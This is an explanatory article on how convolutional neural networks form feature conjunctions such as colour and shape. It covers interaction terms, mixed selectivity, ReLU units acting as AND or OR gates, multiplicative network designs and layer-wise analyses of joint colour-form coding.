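# How convolutional neural networks combine visual features across layers

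## What is a feature conjunction, and how is one measured?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model for processing images. The image enters as a grid of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Engineers use these networks to recognise objects in photographs, and neuroscientists use them as rough models of the visual system. In a trained network, the early layers typically respond to simple properties like edges and patches of colour, and the later layers to more elaborate patterns, such as a red curve, a wheel, or a letter in a particular place.

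A feature is a property of an image, such as colour, orientation or shape, that can take several values. A feature conjunction is a particular combination of those values in one object or place, such as red and circular. Recognition depends on conjunctions because few objects can be identified by a single feature. For example, a tomato has the same colour as a fire engine and roughly the same shape as an orange, so neither colour nor shape alone is enough to identify it.

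### From pixels to units

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high enters the network as 150,528 numbers, arranged in three grids called channels. The channels hold the amounts of red, green and blue light at each pixel. The first layer slides a small window, say 3 by 3 pixels, over the image. At every position, it multiplies each number in the window by a weight and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution, and the set of weights is called a filter.

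A 3×3 filter on a single channel might have weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a uniform patch, the products sum to 0. If the left and middle columns of the patch are dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), the sum is 3. If only the left column is bright, the sum is −3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges by measuring how strongly the image brightens from left to right. A filter with positive weights on the red channel and negative weights on the green one measures redness in the same way.

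The same filter operates at every position, so its results form a new grid, which is one channel of the next layer. Layers commonly have dozens or hundreds of channels. One channel read at one position is a unit, the artificial counterpart of a neuron. The sum then goes through a nonlinear step, usually the rectifier or ReLU, max(0, x), which passes positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. The edge filter's 3 stays 3 and its −3 becomes 0. In *Mixed selectivity*, a review of how neurons combine several variables, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out that the units of artificial networks have, from the beginning, summed many inputs and then applied a nonlinear function to the sum. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which replace each small block of positions with its largest or average value. Pooling shrinks the grid and makes exact position matter less.

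A filter in the second layer has weights for every channel of the first, so it can add the output of an edge channel to the output of a redness channel at the same place. It also draws on a larger part of the image. The region that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. With 3 by 3 windows, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second, and it grows with each further layer.

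Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps until the outputs of the last layer match the labels of example images. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, researchers have to measure what a unit in a middle layer responds to. The basic tool is the tuning curve, a plot of the unit's response against the value of one feature while the others stay fixed. For example, an experimenter might present red bars at twelve orientations and record the response to each. This curve doesn't show how the unit would respond to green bars, which the experimenter needs to know to tell whether the unit responds to a conjunction of color and orientation.

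### How separate codes lose the pairing

Suppose a layer has four units, which respond to red, green, square and circle respectively, anywhere in the image. A red square beside a green circle activates all four units, and so does a green square beside a red circle. A later layer that receives only these four numbers gets the same input from both scenes, so no further computation can recover which colour belongs with which shape. This is the binding problem, which *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (O'Reilly and Busby, 2001) illustrates with a red triangle and a blue square. The problem does not arise when the image contains only one object, because "red" and "square" can then only mean a red square.

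When an image contains two objects, a convolutional network can partly preserve which features belong to which object, because its units have positions. If units on the left respond to red and to a square, those features probably belong to the same object. Position becomes less informative in deeper layers, as pooling merges positions and receptive fields grow until a single one covers both objects.

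One popular solution in neuroscience relies on timing. The neurons for red and for square fire in synchrony with each other but not with those for green and circle, which marks red and square as a pair. A standard convolutional network computes one number for each unit, so it can't use timing in this way. It can, however, contain units that code colour and shape jointly, so that a unit active for a red circle is inactive for a red square. O'Reilly and Busby defend this solution. Deciding whether a given unit codes features jointly requires a quantitative definition.

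### Adding, multiplying and the interaction term

Write r(a, b) for a unit's response to an object of colour a and shape b. In the additive model,

r(a, b) = m + f(a) + g(b),

where m is a baseline, f(a) the contribution of the colour and g(b) the contribution of the shape. In the multiplicative model,

r(a, b) = f(a) g(b),

so that the colour scales whatever the shape produces. The smallest test of the difference uses two colours and two shapes, which give four responses. Let r11 be the response to the green square, r21 to the red square, r12 to the green circle and r22 to the red circle. The interaction term is

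r11 − r12 − r21 + r22.

Three invented units show how it behaves.

| Unit | Green square | Red square | Green circle | Red circle | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Multiplicative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| AND-like | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The additive unit has a baseline of 1, gains 2 for red and gains 3 for a circle. Its interaction term is zero because the terms in the additive model cancel, whatever the values of m, f and g. For the multiplicative unit, red contributes a factor of 3 and a circle a factor of 4, while green and square each contribute a factor of 1. Its interaction term is (f(red) − f(green)) × (g(circle) − g(square)), or 2 × 3 = 6. Changing green to red raises this unit's response by 2 for a square and by 8 for a circle, and the interaction term is the difference between those two effects. With more than two colours or shapes,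 the same calculation applies to every pair of colours and every pair of shapes, and a unit is additive only if all the results are zero.

The interaction term is also relevant to the binding problem. We assume, as a simplification, that a unit's response to two objects is the sum of its responses to each. The additive unit gives 1 + 6 = 7 for a green square with a red circle, and 3 + 4 = 7 for a red square with a green circle, so its response does not distinguish the two scenes. The multiplicative unit gives 13 and 7, and the AND-like unit gives 6 and 0. In each case, the difference between the scenes equals the interaction term.

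The multiplicative unit and the AND-like unit both have an interaction of 6, so this value alone does not identify the kind of unit. An AND-like unit is a special case of the multiplicative model in which the factors for green and square are zero. Distinguishing a graded product from an AND requires comparing the four responses. The multiplicative unit responds to a green circle at a third of its maximum, while the AND-like unit does not respond to it.

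The interaction term can also look misleadingly small beside the effects of the single features. For the AND-like unit, colour alone, shape alone and their interaction each account for exactly a third of the variance among the four responses. An additive model would therefore explain two thirds of the variance of a perfect AND, and about 87 per cent for the multiplicative unit in the table. A good additive fit is thus weak evidence that a unit ignores conjunctions.

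A harder problem is that whether a unit adds or multiplies depends on the scale used to record its response. If we take base-2 logarithms of the multiplicative unit's responses, 1, 3, 4 and 12 become 0, 1.585, 2 and 3.585. The interaction term is now zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The additive unit's responses become 0, 1.585, 2 and 2.585, so its interaction changes from zero to −1. The AND-like unit's interaction stays positive under any rescaling that preserves order, because its three low responses remain equal and its high one remains higher.

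In a network, the natural scale for measuring an interaction is that of the outputs a layer passes to the next. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, so an interaction in them affects what it can compute, while one that appears only after taking logarithms does not. The result still depends on whether a unit is measured before or after its ReLU, because a ReLU can turn an additive sum into an output with an interaction.

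### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have their own terms for these cases, many of them from work on the prefrontal cortex. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) described single neurons there that were tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. As Tye and colleagues use the terms, a neuron has pure selectivity if its activity varies with only one variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if its activity varies with several variables and a weighted sum of them describes it. If no weighted sum describes its activity, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Usage varies, and in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) count additive mixing as "pure" too.

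Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, treat nonlinear mixed selectivity as any interaction effect between two variables. They mention the AND-like cell, which fires for only one combination, as one familiar form. A unit that responds to everything except red circles, with responses 1, 1, 1, 0, also counts because it has an interaction of −1.

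Researchers usually test for a conjunction with regression. They predict the response from the separate variables, then add the product of those variables as another predictor and check whether the prediction improves on held-out data. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* sorts neurons by comparing a model that contains only the two variables with one that also contains their interaction. For a feature with many values, tuning curves give the same information. The orientation curve for red bars is the curve for green bars shifted up or down if colour adds to the response, or stretched vertically if colour multiplies it. *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex* applies this idea to neurons under conditions of high and low firing, treating a regression slope other than 1 as a sign of multiplication and an offset other than 0 as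 a sign of addition.

Recordings from brains have shown both additive and multiplicative combinations. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* reports little sign of interaction between reward and spatial position; most neurons that carried both seemed to add them. *Stable readout of observed actions from format-dependent activity* reports on monkeys' anterior intraparietal neurons, which respond to the sight of actions. Predictions from a multiplicative combination of action and visual format had a median correlation of 0.38 with the recorded responses, against 0.20 for an additive one. Two halves of the same recordings correlated at only 0.33, so the multiplicative model did about as well as the noise allowed. Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes*, likewise found multiplication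 in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. These studies examined different brain regions and different variables, so they hardly contradict one another, but they rule out any general presumption that neurons add or that they multiply.

How a neuron is classified also depends on the choice of variables. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to praise, written or spoken. It has linear mixed selectivity if the variables are written praise and spoken praise, and pure selectivity if the variable is praise. Similarly, a network unit's classification depends on which features the experimenter varied.

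Nonlinear mixed units matter because they let a later unit make distinctions that it couldn't make from pure and linear mixed units alone. For example, a later unit that should be active for green squares and red circles but inactive for red squares and green circles has to solve the exclusive-or problem. If all its inputs are pure or linear mixed, its weighted sum is additive, so its sums for green square and red circle add up to the same total as its sums for red square and green circle. This makes the task impossible, because both sums in the first pair would have to exceed a threshold and both sums in the second would have to fall below it. Adding one AND-like input for red circles makes the task possible. Suppose every input is either 0 or 1, "red" and "circle" each have a weight of −1, and the AND-like unit has a weight of 2. The sums are then 0 for the green square and the red circle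 and −1 for the red square and the green circle, so a threshold of −0.5 separates the two pairs.

Tye and colleagues describe the same fact geometrically. If the responses of three neurons are plotted along three axes, each of the four conditions becomes a point. With pure or linear mixed neurons, the four points form a flat quadrilateral. If one neuron is replaced with a nonlinear mixed one, the points become the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can divide them into any two groups. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, gave mice a problem of this form. They trained the mice to turn towards whichever wall matched a remembered colour, so the correct turn depended on the combination of the memory and the current view. They found that neurons mixing the two emerged as the mice learned the task.

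### The objection from numbers

If conjunctive units are so useful, why not have one for every conjunction? The standard objection is that there are far too many. Johnston and colleagues give a formula for the count. Let there be K features with n values each, and let every unit respond to one particular combination of O of those features. Covering all the combinations takes

(K choose O) × n^O

units, where "K choose O" is the number of ways to pick O features out of K. Two colours and two shapes need four units whether one codes the features separately or jointly, so the toy example hides the problem. With six features of ten values each, separate coding takes 60 units, coding by pairs takes 1,500, coding by triples takes 20,000, and a unit for every complete combination takes a million.

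The extra units make similar stimuli harder to confuse when there is noise. For the same total squared activity, the squared distance between the two most similar stimuli grows in proportion to O. With only colour and shape, joint coding doubles that squared distance. Tye and colleagues respond to the number of units required partly by noting that a real task rarely needs every mixture. Twenty two-valued variables have about a million combinations, but if one task involves ten of them and another task the other ten, 2,048 units cover both.

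O'Reilly and Busby dispute the premise of the objection. They argue that the binding problem comes from assuming that separate units code separate features, and that the number of units grows explosively only if each conjunction needs its own unit. If each unit instead responds to several conjunctions and many units are active at once, the pattern across the units identifies the scene. Two scenes can then be distinguished as long as they produce different patterns. This scheme is called a coarse-coded distributed representation.

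Their worked example has three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle), with a unit for each of the six values. There are 18 scenes of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. These form nine pairs of scenes in which the same colours and shapes are paired differently, and the six units cannot distinguish the two scenes in any pair. A single additional unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle can distinguish them, because it is active for one scene in every pair and inactive for the other. Each pair of scenes leaves out one colour and one shape, which eliminates at most two of the unit's three conjunctions, so at least one remains. If two remain, they share neither colour nor shape, so they occur together in the same scene.

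This method uses seven units, only two fewer than a separate unit for each conjunction would require. It also depends on there being few colours and shapes. With four of each, a unit that matches each colour with one shape does not respond to either member of some pairs. O'Reilly and Busby therefore expect a realistic system to have many such units, partly redundant and none precisely tuned.

They also tested whether ordinary learning would find such a code, using a small recurrent network. Its input was a 4 by 4 array of locations holding two objects, each defined by two active features out of eight. The network had to answer questions about which object was where and how the two stood in relation to each other. It learned to do this with 200 hidden units (the units between input and output), although there were 62,400 possible inputs. Even 200 units that are only on or off can form far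 more patterns than that, so the informative result is that training found a usable code. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relation, while others coded location regardless of object, or object features regardless of location.

The same experiment bears on a second objection to conjunctive codes, that they are too specific to generalise to new inputs. After training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, the network correctly answered roughly 95 per cent of questions about familiar objects in untrained locations. On two new objects, its errors levelled off at about 15 per cent. The result comes from one small model with an artificial input and a learning algorithm, Leabra, that combines error correction with competition between units; a purely error-driven alternative generalised about half as well. The result shows that coarse conjunctive coding can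 work, but leaves open whether a convolutional network trained on photographs learns anything similar.

O'Reilly and Busby thought the brain needs selective attention as well as such codes, so that it can process one object at a time. Taylor's 2022–2023 research project, *Fast and Flexible Conjunction Coding in Biological and Artificial Vision*, similarly proposed two mechanisms. Units with AND-like tuning would arise where the outputs of single-feature units converge, and would code familiar conjunctions quickly. Unfamiliar conjunctions would require slower processing through recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages. A standard convolutional network has no recurrent connections, so it must code any conjunctions in a single forward pass.

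## How can units that add and threshold act as if they multiply?

A standard convolutional network uses weighted sums, ReLUs and sometimes pooling, none of which multiplies one input by another. But a ReLU can turn a sum into an AND, and how completely it does so depends on how much the unit subtracts from the sum before the threshold.

### One threshold on a sum

Take a unit with two inputs, x1 for red and x2 for circle, each equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Its output is

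ReLU(x1 + x2 − b).

| Inputs | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 | Product x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only, or circle only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interaction term | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With b = 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the unit adds. At b = 0.5, the unit still responds to one feature alone, at a third of its response to both. At b = 1, the output equals the product in all four cases. For any b from 0 to 1, the interaction term is (2 − b) − 2(1 − b), which equals b. Above 1, the unit still responds only when both features are present, but its response shrinks until it outputs zero at b = 2. Training can therefore move a unit gradually from adding to AND by changing only b.

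With more inputs, a threshold can also be looser than an AND, requiring only some of the inputs to be active. If n inputs are each 0 or 1, their sum minus (m − 1) is positive whenever at least m of them are active. *Dynamic contrast enhancement and flexible odor codes*, a study of how neurons signal smells, uses such a rule to decide whether an odour is present, and compares it to an OR of ANDs. With ten inputs and m = 7, any of 120 different sets of seven is enough to pass the threshold.

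Inputs in a real network are graded, and for such inputs the AND-like unit with b = 1 differs from a true multiplier. For inputs (0.5, 0.5), the product is 0.25 but the unit gives 0. For (0.8, 0.8), the product is 0.64 and the unit gives 0.6. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the unit's output is below the product by (1 − x1)(1 − x2) if the inputs sum to at least 1, and by x1x2 otherwise. This difference is largest at (0.5, 0.5) and zero whenever either input is exactly 0 or 1, so an experiment that presents each feature only at full strength or not at all cannot distinguish the two kinds of unit.

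Tuning curves measured at intermediate input strengths can distinguish a unit that multiplies from one that adds and thresholds. Suppose the red input is held at 0.5 while the circle input, x2, varies. The multiplier's response is 0.5x2, which has half the slope it has at full red. The threshold unit's response is ReLU(x2 − 0.5), which has the same slope as at full red but starts to rise later. Weakening the red input therefore raises the threshold unit's threshold for the circle, whereas it scales down the multiplier's whole curve.

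The mismatch gets worse when inputs can exceed 1. A red input of 2 with no circle gives an output of 1, although the product is 0, so one strong feature can activate the unit without the other. Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to building logic from weighted sums in *Logical Activation Functions*. With two binary inputs and weights of 1, subtracting 1.5 from the sum gives AND, which is positive only when both inputs are on, and subtracting 0.5 gives OR, which is positive when either is on. If the inputs can take any value, changing just one can make either function give the wrong answer. They instead treat each input as a score that is positive when a feature is probably present and negative when it is probably absent. Their AND function returns the smaller of the two scores, or the sum if both are negative, so strong evidence for red cannot make up for a missing circle.

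### OR, and pooling over positions

Two ReLU units with the same inputs can produce an OR. Write s for x1 + x2. Then

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

equals 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1 and 2. The next layer does the subtraction with weights of 1 and −1. For binary inputs this is the sum minus the product, and its interaction term is −1. One ReLU unit is not enough. If it gives 0 for neither feature and 1 for each alone, it must give at least 2 for both.

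Changing the second weight from −1 to −2 gives 0, 1 and 0, which is the exclusive-or that no weighted sum of pure and linear mixed units can compute. Training will not necessarily find such weights. Lowe and colleagues trained very small networks to tell whether the number of positive inputs, out of four, was odd or even. A network whose units compared the signs of their two inputs learned to classify every combination correctly. The same small design with ReLUs reached only 60 per cent accuracy on this two-way choice, though wider or deeper ReLU networks did better.

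Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a block of positions, is also an OR when its inputs are 0 or 1. All the units in a channel look for the same pattern, so, as *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains, the maximum indicates whether the pattern occurred anywhere in the block, but not where. *Fully-parallel Convolutional Neural Network Hardware* (2020) describes a chip design that represents values as streams of pulses and computes their maximum with a single OR gate, or their minimum with an AND gate. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) uses the maximum as a continuous version of OR, so that a network of logic gates can learn by small adjustments. ReLUs can also compute a maximum, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

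The order of AND and OR matters for the binding problem. If a network first combines red and circle at each position and then pools over positions, the pooled unit is active only when there is a red circle somewhere, although the circle's position is lost. If the network pools first, one unit responds to red anywhere and another to a circle anywhere, and an AND of the two also accepts a red square beside a green circle.

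*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) notes that max pooling makes a network more stable to shifts of the image in some cases and more sensitive to small shifts in others. For example, a shift of one place can change the pooled output. Pooling the responses 0, 1, 1, 0 in pairs gives 1, 1. Shifted one place to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 1, 1, and pooling gives 0, 1.

### Why a first-layer filter can multiply colour by shape

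Before its ReLU, a first-layer filter computes only a sum over pixels. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multiplication in neural networks, describes convolution as capturing linear relations between its inputs. Because colour and shape are not pixels, a filter that is linear in pixels does not have to combine colour and shape by adding them.

Take an object of uniform colour on a black background. Let c_k be the amount of channel k (red, green or blue) in its colour, and let s(x) be 1 at positions the object covers and 0 elsewhere. The pixel value in channel k at position x is then c_k s(x). Now take a filter that has the same spatial pattern v(x) in every channel, scaled by a colour weight u_k. Its weights are u_k v(x), and its sum over the image is

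Σ_k Σ_x u_k v(x) c_k s(x) = (Σ_k u_k c_k)(Σ_x v(x) s(x)) = (u·c)(v·s).

The first factor depends only on the colour and the second only on the shape. Suppose the colour weights are 3 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue, and the spatial pattern sums to 1 over a square and 4 over a circle. The responses to a green square, red square, green circle and red circle are 1, 3, 4 and 12, the same as those of the multiplicative unit in the first section's table. The filter therefore produces an interaction term of 6 without a ReLU.

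Colour and shape are already multiplied together in the image, before the filter adds anything up, because changing an object's colour rescales all of its pixels within each channel. A uniform grey background changes the response by an amount that depends on the shape but not on the colour, so the interaction stays the same. If the filter's spatial pattern differs from channel to channel, the response is a sum of up to three such products, one for each channel. This sum is additive in colour and shape only if the interactions in those products cancel.

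The same filter adds when given other features, such as the contents of the left and right halves of its window. The image in the window is the sum of the two halves, so the response is the sum of their contributions and the interaction is zero. The ReLU that follows can turn this sum into an AND of the two parts. For the same reason, the filter's response before the ReLU to two separate objects on a black background is exactly the sum of its responses to each, as the binding example in the first section assumed.

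Whether early layers "add" therefore depends on which features the experimenter chose and where the responses are measured. Convolutions in every layer sum their inputs. *Reframing neural selectivity through feature–representation compatibility* (Park, 2026), a conference poster, reports the same dependence on the choice of features in the hidden layers of deep networks. Units that appeared to have nonlinear mixed selectivity under one set of features were mostly linear under features chosen to fit the network's own responses. This evidence is preliminary, but the filter derivation is a reason to expect such reversals.

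### Exact products from squares

A unit that squared its input could multiply exactly, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

For 3 and 4, this gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12. Standard networks do not square, but ReLUs can build a chain of straight segments that follows the curve of a square. With s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2, a rough version for inputs between 0 and 1 is

(s + 2 ReLU(s − 1) − |d|) / 4,

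where |d| is ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). That takes four ReLU units, counting one for s. At (0.5, 0.5) the result is 0.25, which is exact. At (0.8, 0.8) it is 0.70, slightly further from 0.64 than the single threshold unit was. But the worst error anywhere drops from 0.25 to 0.0625. Doubling the number of units halves the length of the segments and quarters the worst error, so eight units bring it to about 0.016 and sixteen to about 0.004.

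Stacking layers is more economical. The function

T(t) = 2 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Applying T to its own output gives two peaks, applying it again gives four, and so on. The square is a sum of these zigzags:

t² = t − T(t)/4 − T(T(t))/16 − …

Each additional layer needs only a few units, adds one more term and quarters the error. Ten layers match the accuracy of a single layer with 1,024 segments. These constructions show that stacked sums and ReLUs can approximate multiplication to any desired accuracy, but finding out whether training produces such circuits requires examining the weights of trained networks.

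### Networks with built-in multiplication

Some designers have preferred to put multiplication in directly. Grüning, Martinetz and Barth (2022), in *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision*, took the idea from end-stopped cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to corners and line ends more than to long straight edges. A standard model of such a cell multiplies the outputs of two orientation filters, so that a corner is "horizontal edge AND vertical edge". Their feature-product network, or FP-net, contains blocks that work in three steps:

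1. At each position, the block takes weighted sums of the incoming channels and applies a ReLU.
2. It runs two learned 3 by 3 filters over each resulting channel, normalises each filter's output, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the two outputs position by position.
3. It takes weighted sums of the products and adds the block's original input to the result.

Grüning and colleagues inserted these blocks into existing networks, replacing the first block in each group that works at the same image size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the FP-nets had fewer weights than the originals and made significantly fewer errors in all but one comparison. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard network ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, had an error of 23.61 per cent. An FP version with 26.0 million weights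 had an error of 23.24 per cent, while a smaller one with 24.3 million did slightly worse than the original, at 23.80. For the compact MobileNet-V2, the error fell from 28.71 to 28.53 per cent. The team took the ResNet-50 baseline from a public code repository instead of training it themselves, so the 0.37-point difference is modest evidence for multiplication.

Grüning and colleagues argue that units that multiply can be more sharply tuned than standard units. A standard unit applies its nonlinearity to a single number, the weighted sum of its inputs, so it must respond identically to any two inputs with the same sum. With weights of 1 and 1, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both sum to 1, so no threshold can separate them, but their products are 0.25 and 0. More generally, adding a pattern whose weighted sum is zero doesn't change a standard unit's response to its best stimulus, whereas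 some such patterns reduce a product unit's response. Grüning and colleagues call this sharper tuning hyperselectivity, and it increases with the angle between the two filters that the unit multiplies. They accept that ordinary ReLU networks can form AND terms, but say that this takes a larger network and limits the tuning available.

The restriction follows from algebra for a single unit, but it does not apply to a network, because the four ReLU units of the previous example give the right answers, 0.25 and 0, for this same pair of inputs. The ImageNet results test the remaining claim, about size, only indirectly, since the FP-block changes the block's normalisation and layout as well as adding a product.

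After training, the two filters in most product units pointed in clearly different directions, so multiplying their outputs made the units more selective. But more than 15 per cent of the units had nearly identical filters and gained no extra selectivity. Such units became more common with depth, so in these networks explicit products contributed most to selectivity in the early layers, where Grüning and colleagues had expected corner detectors to be useful. When they measured responses to the uniform areas, edges and corners of a square, they found that multiplication shifted the units towards preferring corners, though clear textbook examples of end-stopping were rare. The FP-nets' predictions also changed less often than those of the original networks under an adversarial attack, which deliberately alters an image to cause errors. Even so, changing each pixel by at most one brightness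 step out of 255 altered 40 to 50 per cent of the predictions across the networks tested.

*Rewrite the Stars* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) later isolated multiplication better by comparing two versions of a simple network that differed only in whether each block added or multiplied its two branches. On ImageNet, the multiplying version was more accurate by 6.5 percentage points with 96 channels and by 3.6 with 288. The narrowing gap fits the claim that networks that add can form the same combinations if they are large enough, though making the networks deeper did not narrow it steadily. With 192 channels, removing the activation functions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in the multiplying version and 33.8 in the adding version. The multiplying version depends much less on activation functions because products are already nonlinear.

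Ma and colleagues explain the advantage by expanding the product. Multiplying two weighted sums of 128 inputs, each with an added constant, yields 8,385 distinct terms, nearly all of them squares or products of pairs of inputs. This gives the unit thousands of pairwise conjunctions without the network needing thousands of channels, but the unit cannot weight them independently because only 258 weights set all 8,385 coefficients.

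Multiplication has since become a common component, though mostly in forms other than the FP-block. In their survey, Chrysos and colleagues list recent examples, including the image classifiers MONet and StarNet (the latter by Ma's group) and the language model design Mamba. A frequent form is the gate, which multiplies one weighted sum by a second that has passed through an S-shaped function, so that the second controls how much of the first gets through. Self-attention, the central operation in many language models, also multiplies quantities computed from its inputs. Chrysos and colleagues favor multiplying position by position mainly because it captures interactions with little computation, and resemblance to end-stopped cells is at most a minor part of their argument.

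### Units that switch between AND-like and OR-like operation

The behaviour of the threshold unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) depends on the strength of its inputs. It needs both inputs to activate when each active input is 0.8, but only one when each is 2. Evanson, Lavrov and colleagues start from the same observation about biological neurons in *Biomimetic computations improve neural network robustness*, a preprint of October 2023. A neuron's firing threshold makes it AND-like for weak inputs and OR-like for strong ones, whereas a convolutional network uses convolution for selectivity and pooling for tolerance of change, and no unit does both.

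Their flexible layer computes a convolution and a max pooling in parallel. Each unit compares the pooled value with a trainable threshold to choose whether to output the convolution or the pooled value. A steep S-shaped function makes this choice nearly all-or-nothing while still allowing the network to learn. Convolution represents the AND-like operation, although a weighted sum acts as an AND only when followed by a suitable threshold, as the table of thresholds shows.

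The standard version of the layer also reverses the biological rule, pooling when the signal is below the threshold and convolving when it is above. Evanson and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, which matches their account of neurons, in a small network trained on pictures of clothing. They attacked the networks with adversarial noise.

| Small network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
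|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | 87.7% | 27.3% |
| Same fixed threshold for all units | 86.3% | 44.4% |
| Standard switching | 85.2% | 36.4% |
| Reversed switching | 84.6% | 31.9% |

Every switching network lost some accuracy on clean images and gained robustness, but the arrangement closest to biology gained the least. In the larger VGG16 network, trained on CIFAR-10, switching lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.4 to 90.2 per cent and raised accuracy under an attack with full access to the network from 24.8 to 33.6 per cent. Under an attack prepared on a different network, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 60.2 and 60.4 per cent. This may be because the steep switch mainly hides the slopes that a full-access attack follows, and does less to make the classification itself more stable.

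The layer had clearer benefits in other tests. It improved learning from only about 1,000 images, and a VGG16 with flexible layers throughout did 14 per cent better on line drawings of the objects it had learned from photographs. That network also coped better with noise but worse with blur and weather effects. Choosing the thresholds at random on every pass worked as well as choosing them by input strength, and better under the strongest attacks. The benefit may therefore come from mixing convolution with pooling rather than from matching the operation to the input. The work appears to be still a preprint with no published replication, so it is best taken as evidence that a network can tolerate such switching, not that networks need it.

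## How does the joint coding of colour and form change from early to late layers?

*Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2021) tested five networks and found that the coding of colour became more dependent on form from early to late layers. In the first layer, the relations between colours were almost the same for every object, and in later layers they depended more and more on the object. This is possible because each layer can build new combinations from those before it. However, a network that learns to name objects has no obvious need to keep colour tied to form, since a red mug and a blue mug get the same label. One might therefore expect colour and form to start out mixed and then separate, until the last layers code the object in the same way whatever its colour.

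### Comparing colour distances across objects

All five networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have many more layers than AlexNet and VGG19. CORnet-S is a small network with recurrent connections, modelled on the primate visual pathway. Taylor and Xu sampled six to nine layers from each network. These included the first layer, layers at the boundaries between the main blocks, and the fully connected layers near the output, where every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. They measured the overall change from the first layer to the penultimate one because the last layer assigns scores to categories.

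The images showed 50 objects, such as a top hat and a necklace, each in 12 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel. All the images had the same average luminance and saturation. Otherwise, even a colour-blind network could have told some hues apart by their contrast with the background. Each object appeared as a textured version that kept its internal detail and as a silhouette in a uniform colour.

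The analysis of each layer had four steps:

1. Present one object in all 12 colours and record the response of every unit in the layer. This gives 12 lists of numbers, one for each colour.
2. Correlate every pair of lists. The resulting 66 correlations describe which colours produce similar responses when they appear on that object. Taylor and Xu call this set the object's colour space.
3. Do the same for the other 49 objects.
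4. Correlate the 66 values for one object with the 66 values for another, and average the result over all 1,225 pairs of objects.

An average near 1 means that the colours keep nearly the same arrangement whichever object they appear on. The average falls if, for example, orange and yellow produce similar responses on a hat but very different ones on a chair. The method is a form of representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of distances between stimuli in one set of responses with that in another. It uses all the units at once, so researchers don't need to find the ones that code colour.

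### The decline across layers

In the first layer, the average correlation was above 0.99 in every network except AlexNet, where it was above 0.98. It stayed high in the lower layers and fell from the middle layers onwards, for both textured objects and silhouettes. To test the decline, Taylor and Xu fitted a straight line to each object pair's correlation against depth. The average slope was significantly negative in all five networks. The clearest drop began at least one sampled layer before the fully connected layers, so the change of layer type does not explain it.

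In a baseline analysis of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the colour labels were shuffled within each object. The average correlation in every layer was almost zero, at most 0.0005. The high values in early layers therefore reflect a real correspondence between the colours of different objects.

The decline was steeper for textured objects than for silhouettes in every network except GoogLeNet. Texture seems to add to the interaction, but an outline is enough to produce one. Since the objects also differed in size and category, Taylor and Xu repeated the test with 12 bars that differed only in orientation, and the correlation again fell with depth. The decline also appeared when they compared responses by Euclidean distance instead of correlation, and when they matched the colours in a scheme based on the network's red, green and blue inputs rather than on human perception.

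Loss of colour information in later layers cannot be the main reason that the correlation between objects' colour arrangements falls. It could lower the correlation, because when all the colours of an object produce nearly the same response, a small change to one response can rearrange the whole pattern. Taylor and Xu tested this by measuring the average distance between the responses to an object's colours in each layer. The distance grew through most of AlexNet, shrank overall in VGG19 and showed no obvious trend in the other three networks, yet the correlation fell in all five. Networks with random weights had the smallest distances, but their colour arrangements differed least from object to object.

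Taylor and Xu generated 100 untrained versions each of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The correlation declined significantly with depth in these networks, but far less than in the trained ones. So convolutions, ReLUs and pooling produce a little interaction between colour and form even with random weights, and learning to classify objects produces much more.

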